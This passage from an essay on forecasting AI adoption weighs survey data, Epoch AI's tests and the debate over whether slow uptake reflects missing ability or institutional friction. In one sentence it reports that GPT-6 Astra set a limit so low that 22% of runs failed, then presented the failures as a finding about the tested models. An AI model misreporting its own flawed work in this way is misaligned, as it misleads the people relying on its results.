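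Esposito and Zhang also think companies will spend too little on tests, because most of the benefits go to others. Suppose a test's maker can collect only a fifth of the test's value to buyers, regulators and rival companies. The maker will stop improving the test once spending another dollar earns it less than a dollar, even though that dollar could still produce up to $5 of value overall. Esposito and Zhang favour public funding, hidden questions and openness about how the test works.

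An employer doesn't have to wait for that, because it only needs to know about its own work. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. Even so, Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes if a colleague had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

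The staff were judging machines that might replace them, which could have made them strict. But they dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a follow-up by Hong (2026), reports on a later round in which none of the six models tested, including those two, met the employee standard.

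## What does slow adoption tell someone forecasting the use of AI?

In Epoch AI's tests, the newest models still fell short of what Epoch expects of an employee. Only about a quarter of American firms say they use AI. The others may be waiting for models that can do the work, in which case use should rise as fast as the models improve. But if managers, computer systems and regulators are holding them back, widespread use could take decades however good the models get.

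### How many firms use AI?

The Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. On that measure, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029.

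The latest figure, 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November, comes from a slightly different question. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) explains that an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in October, which may have confused some respondents. In Willison's chart of the earlier data, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21 to 24% of those with fewer than 50.

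Other counts are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September, but the data cover only customers of Ramp, a corporate card issuer, and miss free tools. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. In a McKinsey survey described by Benaich (2026) in *AI adoption in 2026*, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation used AI, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

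Most firms are tiny, so it matters whether an estimate counts firms or workers. Suppose a town has 90 firms with 5 employees each and 10 firms with 200. If all the big firms and eight of the small ones use AI, only 18% of firms use it, but 83% of workers have an employer that does. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares an estimate that 18% of American firms use AI with one of 78% that weights firms by employment. TechInformed attributes the gap to the size of the early adopters. That can't be the whole explanation, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's own survey by employment and gets only 32%. The two estimates must also differ in who was surveyed or what counted as use.

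Firms that use AI mostly use it lightly. According to the working paper, 57% of them used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks. The executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana, 2025) found that 5% of work tasks accounted for 59% of four million conversations with Claude.

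Few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. In the Census survey for the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok notes that the answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on jobs or productivity over the past three years. The executives expect AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

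Light use may be part of the reason. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in adapting their operations to it were more likely to have cut jobs. This is a correlation, and firms planning to shrink may be more likely to reorganise around AI.

At the leading AI companies, by contrast, AI already writes most of the code. Anthropic estimates that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Other software companies are more cautious. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people at 12 companies. Seven of the companies gave developers AI assistants, four let agents do limited jobs such as reviewing code, and one had several agents working together. None let agents build a whole program. The researchers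 recruited people who already knew about AI, so typical companies are probably further behind.

### Why doesn't AI spread like a new employee?

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called slow diffusion an excuse for models that lack the ability to do most jobs. Firms hire people all the time, even though they can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones and new employees need time to learn how the place works. An AI that worked like a person would have neither problem. It could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, and once one copy had proved itself, the firm could run as many more as it wanted. AI labour should therefore spread faster than human labour. Patel concludes that if firms aren't buying much of it, it can't yet do the work.

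As evidence, he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. One ten-thousandth of $30 trillion is $3 billion, less than the largest of these companies was already earning, so the gap is probably closer to a thousandfold. Even then, revenue is a tiny fraction of what the work is worth.

Patel quotes a version of the argument by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asks how skilled and entrepreneurial immigrants can join an economy immediately, without anyone rebuilding an office or a factory around them. Byrnes argues that human-level AI would also be able to do whatever lets them fit in.

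Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply misses why people are useful. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a training programme for every such task in every laboratory would never be worthwhile. A human assistant learns the task after a few corrections.

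Patel also defends moving the goalposts. He writes that if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work, but it couldn't. General understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning each looked like the last obstacle, yet most of the work stayed with people after models got past each one. Patel concludes that his earlier idea of the work was too narrow, and he expects to discover more missing requirements. In terms of the adoption condition, he infers a large loss of unmeasured quality from the fact that few buyers have let AI take over the work.

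The inference holds only if the other hidden costs are small, which the comparison with new employees is meant to show. The comparison is persuasive about switching costs but weaker on licensing, because even an excellent immigrant surgeon can't operate until she satisfies the licensing authorities, which can take years.

The argument also concerns an AI as flexible as a person, which nobody was selling. For the models that were on sale, revenue depended partly on the tools around them. A reader who replied to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site pointed out that Claude is much less useful for programming through a chat window than through Claude Code, which took serious engineering to build. Without such tools, an observer would have wrongly concluded from the sales figures that the model was useless for coding. Sales figures may be similarly misleading for other kinds of work for which nobody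 has yet built a good tool.

### Why institutions might set the pace

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as language models, from building products and from people and firms adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly.

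Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), after a year of rapid advances. In medicine, for example, they say AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't treat such limits as permanent, and want researchers to ask how trials could be made faster.

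If they are right, firms already have access to more AI capability than they use. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found some direct evidence for this at four of their 12 companies, where experimental systems could do more than the company allowed in everyday work. One company in a safety-regulated industry had built agents that worked through possible malfunctions and judged how severe each would be. To use them in safety work, it would have had to document the limits of their behaviour, which it couldn't do because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

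The executives' hour and a half of AI use a week is weaker evidence of unused ability. It would show this only if more use would have helped, and METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes its tests, which suggests that much of the extra use would not have helped.

The interviews also help show what the two sides disagree about. Companies said their agents lacked information scattered across documents, old code and different departments, which one participant said made for "an unfair comparison" between developers and agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could call this an organisational problem, because the company has to put its records in order before AI can help, while Patel could call it a missing ability, because a new employee would find the information by asking around. One way to settle this is to see whether companies that haven't organised their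 records use later models more.

The evidence so far slightly favours the need to reorganise as the explanation for slow adoption. The one company with several agents working together kept everything on a single cloud platform and had few old systems. Yotzov and colleagues also found that younger firms use AI more, as we would expect if old arrangements slow adoption, though younger firms may do work that suits AI better.

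The institutional view is harder to prove wrong than Patel's. In 2025 its supporters' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, called it strange that GPT-5's disappointing reception had won people over to their view, since their case doesn't depend on any one model. This is consistent, but it means that an impressive model doesn't count against them either, though a sudden rise in use across many industries would.

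### What changed in 2026

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics did much to persuade him. In 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems. By autumn 2026, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, although AI still couldn't pose deep new questions. He thinks AI research suits such a system even better, because AI companies mainly want to know whether a change improves a model and don't need a theory of why.

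This reverses part of his December essay, which called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build one that had it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days after he changed his mind, Patel (2026) says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He still attributes today's slow adoption to missing ability, but he now expects that ability to arrive much sooner.

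Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will set off a runaway acceleration of AI research within three years. He doesn't think there is enough evidence that AI can keep getting more progress out of a fixed stock of chips and data. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

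Over the year, Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption would be slow held up better outside the AI companies than inside them. Firms' use of AI rose by seven percentage points in eleven months, and few firms reported any change in employment. At Anthropic, Claude's share of the research went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. But AI companies have few old systems to replace, they build the tools themselves, and a computer can check much of their work. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The speed of change in software is therefore a poor guide to how fast work that can't be checked automatically will change.

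### Forecasts that gave only one date

Earlier forecasts of automation often went wrong because readers took the date when machines would be able to do a job as the date when workers would lose it. The best-known example is *The Future of Employment*, published by Frey and Michael Osborne in 2013. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether 70 occupations could be automated, and a statistical model extended those judgements to 702. The paper concluded that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Many people read this as a prediction of job losses, although Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear.

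"The Future of Employment" (2013) put the risk of automation at 98% for bank tellers, 97% for cashiers, and 38% for interpreters and translators. Since then, the number of tellers has fallen and the number of interpreters and translators has risen, so the ranking was right for those two occupations. But phones caused much of the fall in teller jobs, and more than three million Americans still worked as cashiers eleven years after the forecast.

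AI researchers have made similar forecasts. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 of them, whose median forecasts were that AI would translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024 and drive a truck by 2027. The translation forecast was about right, or even too cautious. Yet the United States had more translators and interpreters in 2025 than in 2016.

Driverless trucks are forecast for next year, and driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in San Francisco. But even if a machine can drive a truck on most roads in 2027, we won't know from that how many truckers will have work in 2037. Haulage companies would have to replace their trucks, and somebody would still have to secure the loads and deal with customers.

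The researchers' forecasts also depended heavily on whether the survey asked about tasks or jobs. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. For every occupation to be fully automatable, they thought it would take 122 years to reach the same chance. If a job were just a list of tasks, the two dates would be almost the same. Respondents were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both questions, so neither date is a forecast of use.

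Patel's forecast of 2030 is for AI's ability, while Erdil's forecast of 2040 is for full automation, so someone could believe both. They disagree about the next three years, when Erdil thinks superhuman AI is unlikely.

Businesses have done better at forecasting their own use over short periods. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* finds that firms' six-month forecasts were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Even an error that size can be large relative to actual use, which was below 5% of firms in 2023. Firms were at first too optimistic, then briefly too pessimistic. According to TechInformed, they expected use to grow by over a quarter in the six months after the third quarter of 2023, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. Most of these firms were presumably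 reporting plans they had already made, so their accuracy is weak evidence about forecasts five or ten years ahead.

### Working out a forecast

A better forecast starts with one kind of work and the people who would have to buy the machine. In this made-up example, a forecaster wants to know how soon accountants will let AI prepare small businesses' tax returns. A human preparer costs $200 a return and the AI costs $10. On the vendor's test set, the AI makes a serious mistake in 5% of returns and human preparers do so in 6%, and each mistake costs $1,000. The measured advantage is $200 a return, with $190 from the lower price and $10 from fewer serious mistakes, and a forecaster who trusted the test would expect every practice to buy the AI.

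The forecaster first replaces the test score with field evidence. In a trial at a few practices, where clients' records are incomplete, the AI makes serious mistakes in 15% of returns. Unless somebody checks the work, these extra mistakes cost $90 a return.

The next step is to estimate each hidden term, preferably by watching what people do:

- **Unmeasured quality:** clients like talking to the person who did their accounts. When practices offer both kinds of return at different prices, clients need a discount of about $40 to accept the machine's.
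- **Checking cost:** an accountant's review takes half an hour and costs $60. It catches enough mistakes to bring the AI's returns up to the human standard.
- **Switching cost:** installation and training cost $60,000 and last three years. That is $100 a return for a small practice with 200 returns a year, and $10 for a large one with 2,000.
- **Liability:** if nobody signs the return, the insurer charges an extra $30.

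The table shows each practice's gain per return from using the AI, now and with a better model that makes serious mistakes in only 4% of returns.

| | Small practice | Large practice |
|---|---|---|
| Today's model, accountant checks | −$10 | $80 |
| Today's model, nobody checks | −$70 | $20 |
| Better model, accountant checks | −$10 | $80 |
| Better model, nobody checks | $40 | $130 |

Today the large practices buy the AI and keep the accountant's review, while the small ones do not buy it. If there are 900 small practices and 100 large ones, 10% of practices use the AI, but they prepare 53% of the returns. A survey of adoption could accurately give either figure, depending on whether it counts practices or returns.

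The last step is to ask what would change each term. Better models reduce mistakes, but they won't help the small practices as long as the law requires an accountant to check and sign, because reading through a return takes just as long. Dropping the requirement wouldn't help them with today's model, so they would need both changes. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of a good enough model within three years and a 25% chance of a change in the law. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 20%, far below the 80% the forecaster would get by considering only the model. Regulators may be more willing to relax the rule once the model has a good record, but the chance of both can't exceed 25%.

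The small practices in the example lose only $10 a return with today's model, so they would also buy it if installation cost $50,000 instead of $60,000. An AI that could learn a practice's habits by reading its old files, as Patel thinks a human-like worker would, might cut the installation cost by far more than that $10,000. That ability would therefore lower the switching cost, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to fall slowly.

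The numbers will often be rough. A forecaster who can't estimate a term should try a high and a low value, and investigate the term only if the forecast changes a great deal between them.

### How a slow decade could end suddenly

In the accounting example, the AI's error rate could fall from 15% to 4% over several years while no small practice bought it. If the law then changed, all 900 would immediately have reason to buy it. Real practices differ, so use would rise over some years, but the increase would still look sudden to anyone who had watched only the adoption figures.

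Adoption of AI for work with many steps can jump without any change in the law. A machine that is 85% reliable on each part of a ten-part project completes about one project in five acceptably, while one that is 95% reliable completes 60% and one that is 99% reliable completes 90%. A client who has to hire a freelancer to rescue four projects out of five may not use the machine, but a client who has to rescue one in ten probably will.

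The largest jump in adoption would come from an AI that could learn a job as a person does. Patel expects automated AI research to pack as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year, and to lead to systems as generally capable as people. In December he argued that weak sales suggested the models weren't like new employees, and that a model that was like one should spread faster than any employee could. If he is right about automated research, adoption should then rise quickly. Low adoption beforehand would be no evidence against this, because it reflects what earlier models couldn't do.

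Such an AI would still need permission for some kinds of work. It would probably spread first in software, freelance projects and office work that requires no licence. Medicine and other work that legally requires a signature would take longer, unless governments changed the rules quickly. Computing power could also run short if millions of firms wanted it in the same year.

Early signs of faster adoption would appear in field evidence before the share of firms using AI moved much. People would reject the machine's work less often and spend less time checking it, new customers would spend less money before it became useful, and insurers would charge less for work that no person had signed. If rejections and checking times fall steadily while use stays flat, a rule or an installation cost is probably holding buyers back, and use could rise quickly once that obstacle is removed. If they aren't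 falling, a higher benchmark score is little reason to forecast earlier adoption.
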